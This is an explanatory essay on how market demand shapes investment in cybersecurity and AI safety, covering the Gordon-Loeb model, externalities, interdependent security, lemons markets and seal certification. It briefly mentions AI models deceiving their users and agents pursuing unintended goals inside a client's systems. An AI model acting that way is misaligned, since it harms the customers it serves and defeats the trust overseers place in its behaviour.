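# How market demand directs investment in cybersecurity and AI safety

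## What does it mean for demand to direct security and safety work?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems and data against attack. AI safety engineering is technical work to make AI models behave as intended and to prevent harm from their failure or misuse. Companies do much of the work in both fields, so what gets done depends partly on what their customers will pay for. Demand here means willingness to pay, whether by households, firms or government agencies. Economists began to study how demand affects computer security around 2000, and the literature on AI is newer and smaller.

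Defensive security, the work of preventing and detecting attacks and repairing the damage they cause, supports an industry of security vendors, whose main product is protection for other organisations' systems. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell models that customers want for writing software or answering questions, and safety is one of many properties of those models.

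### A firewall and a chatbot

Suppose a travel agency buys a firewall, which filters traffic between its network and the internet. Protection is the only reason to buy one. If the firewall fails, the agency's own booking system goes down, so the price the agency will pay roughly measures how much it values protection.

The same agency then buys access to an AI model to answer its customers' questions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example. The agency wants cheaper customer service, but it also cares about safety because the chatbot could give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation. The agency would pay something to make that rarer, either by training the model further on its own data or by paying the developer to do more safety training. But it pays a single access fee for the whole package,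 so nobody can tell from the fee how much of it was for safety.

In Tsoy's set-up, the agency bears the cost of such accidents. The developer gains from a safer model only by charging more for access, and Tsoy finds that it may invest too little because the fee does not capture the investment's full value to others. The analysis covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes. If someone used the same model to help plan a biological attack, the agency would have had no more reason than anyone else to pay to prevent it.

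### The firm's investment rule

A profit-seeking firm keeps spending on protection as long as the next dollar brings in at least a dollar in extra sales or avoided losses of its own. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies this rule to an imaginary maker of household appliances. A break-in at one of its databases would cost the company $100 million and has a 20% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $20 million. The example assumes that spending *z* million dollars on extra security cuts the chance from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + *z*).

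| Total extra spending | Chance of a breach | Company saves from the last $1 million | Everyone saves, if outsiders would lose another $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $10 million | $20 million |
| $2 million | 6.7% | $3.3 million | $6.7 million |
| $3 million | 5% | $1.7 million | $3.3 million |
| $4 million | 4% | $1 million | $2 million |
| $5 million | 3.3% | $0.7 million | $1.3 million |
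| $6 million | 2.9% | $0.5 million | $0.95 million |

The company stops at $4 million, where the last million just breaks even, and lives with a 4% chance of a breach. (The right-hand column adds an assumption of outside losses that the original example does not have; more on it below.)

In practice, the $100 million is hard to estimate. A breached firm can easily add up its bills for forensics and for notifying customers. But the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) also lists stolen intellectual property, a damaged reputation and a higher cost of capital, some of which are extremely hard to quantify. A firm that underestimates these losses will spend less on security than its own interests justify.

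For a company that sells software or AI models, the same rule applies mostly through sales. Safety pays if buyers will pay more for a safer product, or if more of them will buy it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company that can easily shift resources between responsible development and other parts of development will stop investing in responsible development once its expected return drops below what the other parts could earn. A safety project that returns $1.50 on the dollar can therefore lose out to capability research, work meant to make models able to do more, that returns $3. A firm that could borrow and hire without limit would do both, but skilled researchers and computing power are scarce, so the two compete.

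### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule works well when buyers know how safe each product is and bear the harm themselves. They will then refuse dangerous products or pay less for them, and Askell and colleagues accept the standard result that companies would invest about as much in safety as society would want. Economists have terms for several ways these conditions fail.

The private return on an investment is what it earns or saves for the firm that makes it. The social return adds the gains and losses of everyone else. In the table, the company's private return on a fifth million is $0.7 million, so the company does not spend it. If a breach would also cost its customers and business partners $100 million, the social return on that fifth million is $1.3 million, and society would be better off if the company spent it. Nobody at the company has made a mistake, and the council's report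 calls this "rational underinvestment." Doubling the total harm raised the right amount to spend only from $4 million to $5 million. How much a firm underspends depends on how much good the next dollar would do, as well as on how much harm falls on others. The same gap appears in AI when a developer's extra testing would prevent losses to other people, but no customer would pay the developer to prevent them.

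An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Around 2000, a typical computer virus used the machines it infected to attack somebody else, such as Microsoft's website. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that a rational consumer might well spend $20 to protect his own hard disk from a virus, but might not spend it to prevent an attack on a stranger. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system used to make sexual images of a real person without consent, where the victim had no part in the sale of the system.

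The people who bear such harm can sometimes pay to reduce it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes a landlord who pays a polluter to cut its pollution and recovers the money through higher rents. Bargains like this need clear rights, low bargaining costs and parties who know what they are trading. The future victims of a hijacked computer are poorly placed to bargain because they don't know they will be victims.

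A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. A published fix for a flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, comes close because anyone who runs the system can install it. The closest equivalent in AI is a published research result, such as a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users. Rival developers could adopt it without having paid for the work. Helbling observes that basic research typically needs subsidies because the property rights that let a firm keep the return on an invention are harder to define for general knowledge.

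Information asymmetry means that the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer does not. Most buyers cannot tell whether software is secure, so they have no reason to pay extra for security. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders see little of what AI developers know about a model's training data, the safety problems found during development, and the model's results on internal tests. Sellers' knowledge is also limited, because software vendors often do not know how secure their product is, and AI developers cannot yet reliably predict how a model will behave across all its uses. Disclosure rules can therefore help buyers learn only what sellers already know.

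### What the customer is paying for

How much all this matters depends on the place of protection in the sale.

Demand directs security work most directly when protection is itself the product, as with intrusion detection, which is software that watches a network for signs of a break-in. The organisation that pays is largely the one that benefits, and a vendor that catches more break-ins can advertise that. Even so, demand still follows the buyer's own losses, and the buyer struggles to judge quality. A counterpart in AI is the outside firms that developers pay to design safety tests for their models. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, compare this arrangement to financial auditing and see a similar weakness in it, since a developer may prefer to hire testers whose tests are easier to pass. The developer may then be paying for a passing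 result, which is worth something to it even if the model is not very safe.

Protection may also be a quality of a product that people buy for another reason. Examples are secure coding, which means writing software with few flaws that an attacker could exploit, and reliable instruction-following in an AI model. Customers pay for such a quality only as part of the whole product, and demand for it is much stronger if they can see it. Users notice within minutes whether a model does what they asked. Delaney and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer it towards answers they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made models more helpful. Demand encourages secure coding less, because customers don't see a flaw until somebody exploits it, and testing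 for flaws takes time away from new features.

Some protection mainly benefits people who are not customers. Safeguards that stop a model from helping someone design a biological weapon are the clearest example. The travel agency gets almost nothing from them, and the would-be attacker is a paying customer who would prefer a model without them. Askell and colleagues describe a similar problem with facial recognition. A company might prefer to build a system that nobody can use to suppress political speech, but the safeguards may cost more than they bring in if no law holds the company responsible for misuse. Microsoft, which sells the technology, responded by asking for regulation.

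Research on models that pursue unintended goals mostly belongs in the same category as weapons safeguards. Delaney and colleagues think that most of the danger from power-seeking models lies in the future, so work on it now does little for a company's reputation, and that some of the remedies would make AI agents less useful. But an agent that pursues the wrong goal inside a client's systems harms the client. As customers hand over more work to agents, they should become more willing to pay for this research, or at least for the part that deals with failures they can observe.

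The same work often protects both customers and outsiders. Good brakes protect pedestrians as well as the driver who paid for the car. Training a model not to insult customers uses some of the same methods as training it to refuse requests for weapon designs. Customers' money can therefore fund some of the work that protects outsiders, but not the parts that need their own data and tests, or refusals that customers dislike. A government can also buy protection on the public's behalf, as it does with policing.

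### Other reasons companies spend

Companies also spend on safety for reasons that have little to do with customers, so any measure of demand has to exclude that spending.

Law is the most obvious influence on this spending other than demand. A court can hold a company liable, which means making it pay for harm it has caused, and a regulator can require tests before a release or impose a fine afterwards. Under the investment rule, both count as losses that the firm can avoid by spending on protection, so a firm may follow the rule exactly and still be responding more to law than to buyers. Insurance works similarly if insurers charge careless clients more.

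People's convictions can also direct safety work, independently of demand. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but add that the companies may become more profit-driven as the sums of money involved grow. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit in order to study a kind of worst case, and they warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. One pattern in published research looks more like the result of conviction than of demand. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, was the second-largest category of safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted at the three companies between 2022 and mid-2024, although few customers would notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote roughly two thirds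 of the interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues think may reflect the company's values and history. Another explanation they offer is that such work impresses the researchers whom AI companies want to hire.

A developer's reputation with governments can lead it to do more safety work or less. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers may want to design safety tests themselves so they can shape the tests to their own benefit. Strauss and colleagues' *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies have a commercial reason not to look too closely at harms from products already on sale, since bad findings could hurt sales or lead to stricter rules.

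These motives are difficult to separate in any single decision. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Probably few customers had asked for them. The companies may have acted from conviction, fear of lawsuits or concern about regulators, and outsiders cannot tell which from the decision alone.

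Sales of security products overstate what customers would spend voluntarily. For example, a bank may buy intrusion detection because its regulator requires it to monitor its network. The vendor counts that revenue like any other, but would lose some of it if the requirement were dropped. An AI developer's safety budget is even weaker evidence of demand, because customers usually don't pay a separate price for safety.

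## How much security will a firm buy when others share its losses?

The appliance maker that stopped at $4 million was using a simplified version of the standard model of security spending. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out that model for one firm protecting one "information set", such as a customer list, a strategic plan or a website. Other researchers have since added losses to outsiders, firms whose poor security puts others at risk, and attackers who choose their targets. Most of these additions give a firm reason to spend less than is best for society, but a firm can spend too much when attackers choose their targets.

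### One firm on its own

Call the probability of a breach *v* if the firm spends nothing extra, and call the money it would lose *L*. (Gordon and Loeb also allow for the chance that nobody attacks at all, and fold it into *L*.) If the firm spends *z*, the probability falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), which they call the breach probability function. The spending saves the firm [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* on average, so its net gain is

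[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The firm picks the *z* that makes this as large as possible. It spends until one more dollar cuts the expected loss by one dollar, or spends nothing if even the first dollar would save less than one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb put three conditions on *S*. Information that nobody could breach stays safe whatever the firm spends. Spending nothing leaves the probability of a breach at *v*. Each extra dollar lowers that probability by less than the dollar before, and enough spending brings it as close to zero as you like without reaching it. They also assume the firm cares only about average losses, so it would be indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and a 10% chance of losing $10 million. Few managers would feel that way about a loss that could destroy the company, so Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes and the protection of national assets.

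Suppose a breach would cost a firm *L* = $10 million, and the chance of a breach is *v* = 0.5 without security spending and *S* = *v*/(*z* + 1) when the firm spends *z* million dollars. The expected loss starts at $5 million. The next dollar of spending reduces it by 5/(*z* + 1)² dollars, so the firm stops when that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when *z* + 1 is the square root of 5. It therefore spends about $1.24 million, which lowers the chance of a breach from 50% to 22% and the expected loss to $2.24 million. After subtracting the spending, the firm's expected gain is $1.53 million.

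A firm should not always spend more to protect more vulnerable information. With the alternative function *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's cases, a firm with $400,000 at stake spends nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. As an example of information too vulnerable to be worth protecting, they describe a company that wants to keep the planned sale of a division secret. So many employees and business contacts could leak the news that watching them all would cost more than it saved.

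### Where the 37% comes from

The firm in the example spends about 25% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of functions they studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The example belongs to the family *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, for which the maximum is 25% when β is 1 and rises towards 37% as β increases.

The percentage applies to the expected loss, which is usually much smaller than the damage a breach would do. Gordon and Loeb write that security vendors naturally talk about the huge potential losses, while expected losses are typically a tenth as large. A firm with a 5% chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $500,000 and should spend at most about $184,000 on security under their rule.

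*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives a short proof that covers many more functions. The proof requires log-convexity, meaning that each dollar spent removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let *z* be the firm's optimal spending and *R* the expected loss that remains after it. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which is a fraction 1/*R* of what is left, and every earlier dollar removes at least that fraction. Without any spending, the expected loss would therefore be at least *R* × e^(*z*/*R*). Spending as a share of that original loss is then at most (*z*/*R*) × e^(−*z*/*R*), which peaks at 1/e when *z* equals *R*.

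There is some reason to expect the condition to hold. Lelarge considers a firm choosing among independent protections, each of which stops a given percentage of the attacks that get past the others. A sensible firm buys the best value first, so later purchases stop a smaller percentage per dollar.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applied to every function that met their three conditions. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson 2006) showed that it does not, using threats that a firm can remove completely, or almost completely, at a finite price. If complete protection cost our firm $5 million, for instance, then under one of these functions, it would spend close to $2.5 million, half of its expected loss. Dropping a technical requirement about smoothness pushed that share close to 100%. In these cases, later dollars remove a larger percentage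 of the remaining risk than earlier ones.

Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, some of which drop the assumption that each dollar achieves less than the one before. In one, the first dollars achieve little and the next ones a lot, as might happen if a night shift of security staff is useless until it is fully staffed. According to *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021), a 2012 paper by the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov also ties the 37% result to log-convexity. So the rule is sound for a firm that can buy the best protections first and always has a slightly worse one left to buy. I don't expect it to hold when fixed costs are large, and Gordon and Loeb assume there are none.

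Krutilla and colleagues object that the original model covers a single period, as if a firm had to buy all its protection again every year. Suppose that security equipment loses 15% of its value a year and that the firm needs a 5% return on its money. With expected losses of $5 million a year, the firm would build up $4 million of equipment and then spend $600,000 a year to maintain it. A firm that looks only one year ahead will therefore build too small a system, even for its own interests.

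### Losses that land outside

If the same breach would also cost the firm's customers and suppliers $30 million, the firm's own calculation would not change. But the expected loss for everyone combined would start at $20 million, and more spending would be worthwhile for the group until *z* + 1 reached the square root of 20.

| $ million, except the second row | What the firm chooses | What is best for everyone |
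|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.24 | 3.47 |
| Chance of a breach | 22% | 11% |
| Firm's remaining expected loss | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Outsiders' remaining expected loss | 6.71 | 3.35 |
| Total cost | 10.18 | 7.94 |

Moving from the first column to the second would leave the firm $1.12 million worse off and the outsiders $3.35 million better off. Both sides could therefore gain from a bargain like the landlord's with the polluter, if the outsiders can organise one.

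The total loss is four times the firm's own, but the best level of spending is a little under three times what the firm chooses, because extra spending brings diminishing returns, as it did for the appliance maker.

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their ceiling to include losses borne by others. The socially best amount to spend is at most 37% of everyone's expected loss. In this example that is $7.4 million, more than the $5 million the firm itself stood to lose. Krutilla and colleagues report that the ceiling exceeds the firm's own expected loss once outside losses reach about 1.72 times the private ones, and that the 2015 paper describes this as likely in practice. The best amount in the example is less than half the ceiling. Still, a board that treated its own expected loss as the limit on sensible spending could spend far less than society needs.

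### When the neighbour's carelessness spreads

The outsiders in that example could not protect themselves. When outsiders can, as is often the case, each firm's decision depends on what the others do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with the example of airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that entered the baggage system in Malta. The bag reached the aircraft through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not.

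Two airlines, A and B, each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of checking in a bag with a bomb (*p* = 0.2). Each airline also has a 10% chance of receiving a bomb from the other if the other does not screen (*q* = 0.1). These probabilities are far too high for real aviation, but they keep the arithmetic simple. A bomb costs the airline 100, and screening costs 19. The table gives each airline's expected cost, with A's first.

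| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | 19, 19 | 29, 20 |
| **A does not screen** | 20, 29 | 28, 28 |

If both screen, each pays 19 and faces no risk. If only A screens, it pays 19 and still has a 10% chance of losing 100, for a total expected cost of 29. If neither screens, each expects to lose 20 to bombs in its own bags and another 8 to bombs in bags from the other airline. The second figure is 8 rather than 10 because Kunreuther and Heal assume a second bomb adds no further loss, and in a fifth of cases a bomb in the airline's own bags has already caused the loss.

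Both "everyone screens" and "nobody screens" are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither airline can do better by changing only its own decision. If B screens, A saves 1 by screening too. If B does not, screening would cost A 19 but reduce its losses by only 18, because one time in ten a bag from B would destroy the plane anyway. Two airlines that each expect the other not to screen can therefore keep paying 28 each, though each would pay only 19 if both screened.

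Each airline's incentive to screen depends on the price of screening. Below 18, each screens whatever the other does. Between 18 and 20, each will screen if it trusts the other to, so a believable promise from one is enough. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could create that trust by refusing bags from members that do not screen. Between 20 and 28, both would gain if both screened, but each would rather leave it to the other. A promise won't solve this prisoner's dilemma because each airline would want to break its own.

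Firms have less incentive to buy security on a computer network than airlines have to screen for bombs. A bomb explodes only once, so each additional airline adds little to the danger the others face. With ten airlines, one that expects no help from the others will still pay up to 18.1 for screening. Because a virus can infect every machine it reaches, a firm in a network of ten that expects no help will pay only up to 7.7, given the same probabilities, and that amount falls towards zero as the network grows.

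Demand can also tip, so that a few purchases lead every other firm to buy. Suppose protection costs 10 in the ten-firm network. No firm will buy it if none of the others has it. Once three firms have it, it is worth 10.6 to each of the others, and more after every purchase, so the remaining seven buy it as well. A vendor could therefore have ten customers or none for the same product at the same price, and its sales would be a poor measure of how much the firms stand to lose.

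How much security a firm buys depends on what the protection blocks. Kunreuther and Heal assume that it stops direct attacks but not infections from inside the network, which a computer treats as friendly. Protection is then worth more to a firm when others are protected too, because they are less likely to infect it anyway. A vaccine also protects against infection by other people, so if you can only catch the disease from someone else and everyone else is vaccinated, you don't need it. Demand for this kind of protection falls as it spreads. Lelarge finds that both patterns can occur in large networks, and that firms underinvest in either case because part of the benefit always goes to others.

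### Who pays for a shared defence

Sometimes several parties contribute to one defence, like citizens building a city wall. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest part. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters. Firms that all look for flaws in the same free software come close to the total-effort case. A shared network is a weakest-link case if an attacker can enter it through any member's stolen password. A good patch that anyone can install is a best-shot case, because a second patch for the same flaw adds nothing.

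The earlier example can show the difference. Suppose two identical firms each stand to lose $10 million, with the same breach function. The spending that counts could be the sum of what the two firms spend, the smaller of the two amounts, or the larger.

| | What the firms choose | What is best for both |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $1.24 million between them | $2.16 million between them |
| Weakest link | $1.24 million each, or any lower equal amount | $1.24 million each |
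| Best shot | $1.24 million by one firm | $2.16 million by one firm |

When security depends on the firms' total effort, two firms together spend no more than one would alone. If one gains more per dollar than the other, it pays for everything and the other pays nothing. With ten identical firms, the total is still $1.24 million, although the best amount has risen to $6.07 million. So a widely used piece of free software can have thousands of corporate users but only about as much money for its security as its most interested user would have paid alone.

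In the weakest-link case, where everyone's security depends on the firm that spends least, firms have less room to free ride, because a firm that cuts its spending also weakens its own protection. A firm also gains nothing by spending more than its neighbour. Two identical firms can reach the best outcome, but they can also get stuck at lower spending, even at zero, each waiting for the other. Varian thinks it natural to expect the best of these equilibria. I find that optimistic for firms that cannot see each other's spending.

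Firms can also buy too little protection when their costs differ. If one firm had to pay twice as much as the other for the same protection, it would stop at a level that costs the other only $0.58 million. The other would have no reason to buy more, although the best level for the two together would cost it $0.83 million. Varian concludes that adding members tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include both someone who can provide security cheaply and someone who finds it very expensive.

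The order in which firms decide can also affect how much security they buy. A firm that can move first and visibly contribute nothing may force the others to pay, even when it has the most to gain. In the total-effort case, firms that decide in turn never produce more security than firms that decide at the same time, and sometimes produce less.

### Sending the burglar next door

In the cases so far, one firm's protection has helped its neighbours or had no effect on them, but it can also harm them. Kunreuther and Heal consider a burglar choosing among identical houses. A household that puts up an alarm and a sign sends the burglar to another house.

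Suppose a burglar will rob one of the ten houses on a street, and a robbery costs the victim 100. Each household expects to lose 10, so nobody buys an alarm that costs 15. Then an insurer requires four households to install one. The burglar now chooses among the other six, which each expect to lose 16.7, so they buy alarms too. The ten households have spent 150 to prevent a loss of 100. If the burglar moves to the next street, they have spent 150 without reducing society's losses. Each household acted sensibly, but its alarm worked partly by diverting the burglar to someone else.

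One firm's cybersecurity can help or harm other firms, depending on the attacker. When a protected machine blocks a self-spreading virus, the virus isn't redirected to another victim, so the protection mostly helps other people. But a criminal gang that wants a ransom from any hospital that will pay can move on to another hospital if the first is well protected. *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment* (Hausken, 2006) studies this second kind of attacker, treating attackers as competitors for the firms' assets. Real networks face both kinds at once, so the net effect on other firms could be positive or negative.

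Attackers who respond to defences also change how much a single firm should spend. In a short model at the end of Varian's paper, the attacker gives up if the cost of defence, relative to what the defender has at stake, is lower than the cost of attack relative to the attacker's gain. The defender then spends just enough to keep the attacker away. If the defender's ratio is the higher one, it has to spend as much as it can. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) likewise finds that a rational firm may spend up to the whole potential loss *L*, and that Gordon and Loeb's model gives too low a figure over a broad range of vulnerabilities. High spending therefore doesn't prove waste, and to judge whether it was wasteful you would have to find out where the attacker went next.

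Hidden protection has the opposite effect. LoJack is a car-tracking device that a thief cannot see, so it makes every car in the area riskier to steal. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, which found that in high-crime areas an extra LoJack could benefit society by up to 15 times its cost, while the owners who bought the devices received less than a tenth of the benefit. If this carries over to computers, customers will tend to buy too much protection that visibly makes them a less attractive target than their neighbours, and too little hidden protection that helps catch attackers.

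### Can anyone measure the inputs?

To use any of this, a firm would need estimates of *v*, *L* and *S*. Gordon and Loeb admit that no simple procedure exists for estimating the probability of an attack or of its success, and that very large losses are a particular problem. *A Framework for Classifying and Comparing Models of Cyber Security Investment* (Rue, Pfleeger and Ortiz, 2007) adds that firms are unsure how well countermeasures work.

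*L* at least has a clear meaning, although it covers a lot. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, includes in it losses from any failure of security, so altered records and unavailable systems count as well as stolen data. The firm's spending is fairly sensitive to *L*. If the firm in the example thought a breach would cost $5 million instead of $10 million, it would spend $0.58 million. At $20 million it would spend $2.16 million. A proportional error in *v* would have the same effect, and few firms can know either number to within a factor of two.

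The breach function is even harder to estimate, because it describes what would have happened at levels of spending that the firm never tried. Gordon and Loeb's later article with Zhou, *Investing in Cybersecurity*, offers no absolute procedure for estimating how productive each extra million is, and assumes a formula for the appliance maker in its example. Willemson sees no reason to think that either of the original families of functions matches any real case. Applying the function to AI, as one model of the AI supply chain does, raises the same problem, with less data available.

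If more spending reduces the risk and attackers do not move elsewhere, adding outsiders' losses never lowers the best amount to spend, whatever the shape of *S*. So the case that firms underspend when others share their losses is much stronger than any dollar estimate of how much they underspend. The 37% rule is also weaker than that case, and I would use it to check a vendor's sales pitch but not to set a budget.

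An interdependent firm would also have to estimate how secure its partners are and how likely their problems are to reach its own systems. Even after a loss, tracing the source may take a long time. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag had held the bomb and where it had come from. The same difficulty makes it hard to make the careless party pay for the damage.

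## Do buyers reward secure products?

A company choosing between two operating systems can quickly compare their prices and features, but often nobody has yet found the flaws that will hurt it.

### A market for lemons

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) explains why bad security products drive out good ones, using the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which buyers can't judge quality. Akerlof's example was used cars. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which and the buyers don't. A buyer who thinks the two equally likely will pay $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are for sale, and once buyers notice this the price drops to $1,000. No good cars are sold, although buyers would have paid $3,000 for one they could recognise.

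Whether the market collapses depends on the lowest price the owners of good cars will accept. If they would take $1,800, all 200 cars would sell at $2,000. But if 70% of the cars were lemons, an average car would be worth only $1,600, and the owners of good cars would again refuse to sell.

A software vendor decides how much to spend on quality, whereas a used car's quality is already fixed when it goes on sale. *Information Security Economics* (Anderson and Moore, 2008) gives the example of customers who can't tell good antivirus software from bad, and so have no reason to pay $20 for the better product when another costs $10. The vendor of the better product has no reason to withdraw it, because another copy costs almost nothing to make. But the vendor can save money on the next version by cutting the testing and careful programming that made the product better, since customers will pay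 the same price without them. In *Economics and Internet Security* (2011), Moore and Anderson expect the savings to go into marketing, which customers notice. Buyers of AI models have similar trouble judging safety.

Buyers also know little about the threats. Moore and Anderson mention that AT&T's chief security officer told the US Congress in 2009 that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year in profit, which would have been about 7% of US GDP. Moore and Anderson's own guess was a few billion dollars. Banks and other victims tend to keep quiet about losses to protect their reputations. A buyer who hears mostly from sellers could easily spend too much on a frightening threat and too little on a common one.

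A trusted brand can sometimes solve the lemons problem, because a company with a good name could damage it by selling bad products. But the person choosing a security product is often an employee who is worried about their own career. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because they won't be fired for it if something goes wrong.

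Another idea is to measure how expensive a product is to break. The Mozilla Foundation offered anyone $500 for each critical flaw they found in its Firefox browser. If a vendor offered $10,000 and nobody claimed it for a year, customers would have some evidence that the flaws were hard to find. By 2008 two companies were openly buying flaws, but according to Anderson and Moore, neither published its prices, so customers could not use them to compare products.

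### Shipping early

Even a buyer who could recognise the more secure product might not choose it. Software is worth more to each user when more people use it, partly because other companies then write programs that work with it. The first copy can cost millions to produce, while further copies cost almost nothing. Switching products is also expensive once customers have trained their staff and built other systems around the one they have. Anderson argues that these features tend to leave one dominant firm in a market, so a vendor that spends an extra year on security may lose the market to a rival that ships sooner. He considers "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such a market.

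A company with a new operating system also needs other developers to write programs for it, and security makes their work harder. Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security. Windows NT could restrict which files a program opened, but most applications ran with an administrator's powers, so the restrictions often made no difference.

The cost of switching limits how much customers can punish a vendor after buying its product. If moving to a rival's system would cost a company $1 million, it will tolerate nearly $1 million in extra losses from attacks before it leaves. A dominant vendor may later add a lot of security, but of a kind that makes leaving harder. A maker of authentication chips told Anderson that some laser printers check whether a toner cartridge is genuine and, if it is not, print at a lower resolution without telling the user. The customer pays for that security,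 which protects the printer company's toner sales.

Some security tools are also of little use until other people use them. Moore and Anderson give this as a reason DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that the internet address it receives for a website is genuine, spread slowly. SSH, which encrypts a connection to a distant computer, spread widely because it protected even the first firm to install it.

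### Who pays for the certificate?

If buyers cannot judge quality themselves, an independent expert could do it for them. A seal of approval from that expert is useful only if good products get it more often than bad ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether this held for the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year.

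Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software gave a new email address to every sign-up form it found, then counted the junk mail that arrived. It also used test machines to install the programs that sites offered and look for spyware. He compared about half a million popular sites.

| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
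| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones, so a well-informed shopper would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. This is an example of adverse selection, in which a deal most attracts the people the other side should avoid. Here, sites with a bad reputation or bad intentions had more use for a seal.

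The difference shrank but remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, a useful check because complicated sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. It had also grown over time. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, while 3.4% of the 1,554 with it in January 2006 were. (The second figure is below 5.4% because it includes less popular sites. Edelman also had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.) Companies like Microsoft and eBay made the seal more trusted by displaying it, and less reputable companies could then benefit from that trust by buying the seal.

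TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe's rules allowed some practices that SiteAdvisor tested for. For example, a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Edelman also found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required a member to change anything in response to any of them.

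BBBOnLine examined applicants more carefully and seems to have done better, though three bad sites are too few to be sure. Among sites with forms or downloads, its seal was associated with slightly worse behaviour, but this could also be chance. The stricter seal was not a commercial success. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Shoppers seem willing to pay for reassurance. Edelman cites research on price-comparison sites which found that merchants with seals charged more without losing customers. A certifier paid by websites can sell that reassurance without doing much checking.

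Corporate and government buyers have a more elaborate equivalent called the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor chooses and pays a licensed laboratory to do the evaluation. Anderson argues that vendors therefore shop around for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions. A laboratory could in theory lose its licence for bad work, but he had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory, though disputed cases are not a fair sample of all evaluations. But Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that when independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products held up no better than others. The countries in the scheme eventually replaced detailed examinations of products with narrower tests of particular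 features.

### What a breach does to the share price

If customers punish insecure companies, investors should expect lower profits when a breach or a flaw becomes public. Economists look for this reaction in share prices, using event studies. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved that day given the rest of the market, and attribute the difference between the actual and estimated movement to the news.

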